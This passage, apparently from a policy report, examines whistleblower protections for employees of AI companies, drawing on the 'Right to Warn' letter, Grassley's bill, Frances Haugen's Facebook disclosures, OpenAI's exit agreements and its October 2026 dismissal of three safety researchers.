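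On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

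The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would close much of the gap in federal law. It would protect anyone who reports a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. A worker could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to a federal court. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

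Grassley's bill, like SB 53, protects reports to the government and inside the company. Neither would cover an employee who told an outside evaluator such as METR about a danger, although METR would understand it better than most officials. The argument for leaving evaluators out is that a company cannot protect its secrets if every employee may choose which outside experts to tell, and that evaluators cannot order a company to do anything. The argument for including them is that a regulator with no AI specialists may not recognise a serious report.

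### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen avoided the same problem by presenting a danger to children as a complaint that the company had misled investors. She joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2019 as a product manager on a political misinformation team, which the company broke up after the 2020 election. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussions, mostly by photographing her screen.

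| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 to May 2021 | Haugen copies documents and begins talking to a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* |
| 13 September 2021 | The *Journal* starts publishing articles based on them |
| September 2021 | Her lawyers have filed at least eight complaints with the SEC by about this time |
| 3 October 2021 | She reveals her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* |
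| 5 October 2021 | She testifies to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal |
| 18 November 2021 | State attorneys general announce an investigation of Instagram |
| 24 October 2023 | A group of 33 states sues Meta in federal court |
| 26 August 2026 | Meta and the states announce a settlement of up to $17.1 billion |

Senators knew roughly what to ask Facebook before they saw her documents, but only an insider could show them that the company already had an answer. In August 2021, Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Facebook to ask whether its research had ever found that its products harmed children's mental health. The company's reply did not disclose the research. The *Journal* then published a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." On 30 September, senators questioned Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, about the findings.

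Haugen's lawyers told the SEC that Facebook had misled investors by making public statements that its private findings contradicted. This brought her within the SEC's whistleblower programme, although her real concern was the effect on users. The SEC has not publicly brought a case based on her complaints. The programme pays awards for SEC cases and some related ones, but not for a civil settlement with states, so Meta's multibillion-dollar settlement does not appear to have earned her an award. The press and the state attorneys general did most to hold Meta accountable.

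Haugen was only partly responsible for the result. The states investigated for almost two years before they sued, and collected their own documents and depositions. But investigators knew what to demand because they had already read some of the material. She had also chosen documents that were clear without her explanation, so the states did not have to rely on her memory or her opinion of Zuckerberg.

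### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign and said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

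On 18 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it. Four days later Vox published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to do so, and Altman had signed them. This is the clearest example in the industry of an insider's document contradicting a chief executive. The documents do not prove that he lied, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them. His statement was also not under oath. OpenAI quickly released former staff from their promise not to criticize the company and said it would not take their shares.

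In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that anonymous whistleblowers had written to the SEC asking it to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements broke SEC Rule 21F-17, and the agency could have punished OpenAI without identifying anyone they had silenced. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC has not announced any action.

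On 17 September 2024 William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Toner and former employees of Google and Meta. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers there steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, could have sent the company a precise question about this claim, and access records would have helped to test the answer. No OpenAI executive appears to have responded to the claim under oath.

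### The dismissals of October 2026

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the evidence or name the policies. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini,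 2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not connect it to METR or Hugging Face.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, according to Constantin. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, so the company had reason to worry about its secrets.

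Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied going beyond their jobs in any dealings with outsiders. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that Korbak had followed the policies that existed then. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

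Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about a model design that is harder to monitor. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job," said OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR.

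The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests, because OpenAI may have had a rule about Signal that the researchers broke while doing what they believed their managers wanted. The policy in force on the relevant day, the messages approving Balesni's work and Wang's request to the IT department would settle much of the dispute, if they exist. Nobody outside the company has seen them.

Casar called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but they probably do not qualify as such under the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, pointed out that California protects disclosures to the government or within a company, but not to private third parties or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thought the law probably should not protect those outside disclosures, and he withheld judgement on the dismissals themselves. The researchers'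 defence that they were doing authorised work is also hard to reconcile with a whistleblower claim. California employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, including a mistaken one.

Their best legal argument may concern what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied whether humans can monitor advanced models, so SB 53 probably covers them. Balesni said he had discussed the loss of monitorability with directors and senior executives. If he described a specific catastrophic danger and a court found that doing so contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. It is not known whether he did, and none of the three appears to have sued.

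In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to punish staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in mid-November OpenAI signed an agreement to let METR work inside the company. The researchers also warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is plausible but almost impossible to measure, because outsiders cannot count the employees who stay silent out of fear.

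### Costs and mistakes

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had shared a memo about its security with the board. He said the company told him the memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning", a claim that thezvi's *OpenAI #8* set out at length. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is true, because employers seldom write down an unlawful motive and can often cite a lawful one.

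Whistleblowers who prevail can still face large legal bills. Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee, told regulators and *The Wall Street Journal* about the company's unreliable blood tests, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers when the company pursued him. His colleague Erika Cheung wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories in September 2015. Inspectors arrived that autumn. In July 2016, a year before Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes answered the SEC's questions under oath, the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for two years. The agency could act quickly on Cheung's report because it already had rules on laboratory testing and the power to close a laboratory. No American agency has comparable power over a frontier AI developer's tests.

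Trade secrets create another risk for whistleblowers. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover giving the same information to an evaluator or a journalist, and it may not cover reporting a danger that breaks no law. AI companies do have good reason to keep such information secret, since a memo about a weak safeguard may also explain how to get past it, and a description of a model's design could be very valuable to a competitor.

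Insiders usually see only part of the company. Facebook pointed out that Haugen had not worked on child safety and had never attended a meeting where senior executives made decisions. It also said that the slide about one in three teenage girls referred only to girls who already had body-image problems, and that some of the findings came from small studies. The points about the slide were fair, but they did not explain why the company had kept the research from senators. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised a different problem in 2024, which is that when people warn only in general terms because they fear breaking their agreements, readers cannot tell how serious the danger is.

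Insiders are sometimes wrong. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, after giving documents to a senator's office. Google said his claims were unfounded and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. Nearly all the researchers who commented thought he was mistaken. SB 53 and the SEC's rules protect employees who make honest mistakes, provided they had reasonable grounds for the report. A mistaken report can still bring the company bad publicity, which a committee can limit by checking reports before any hearing.
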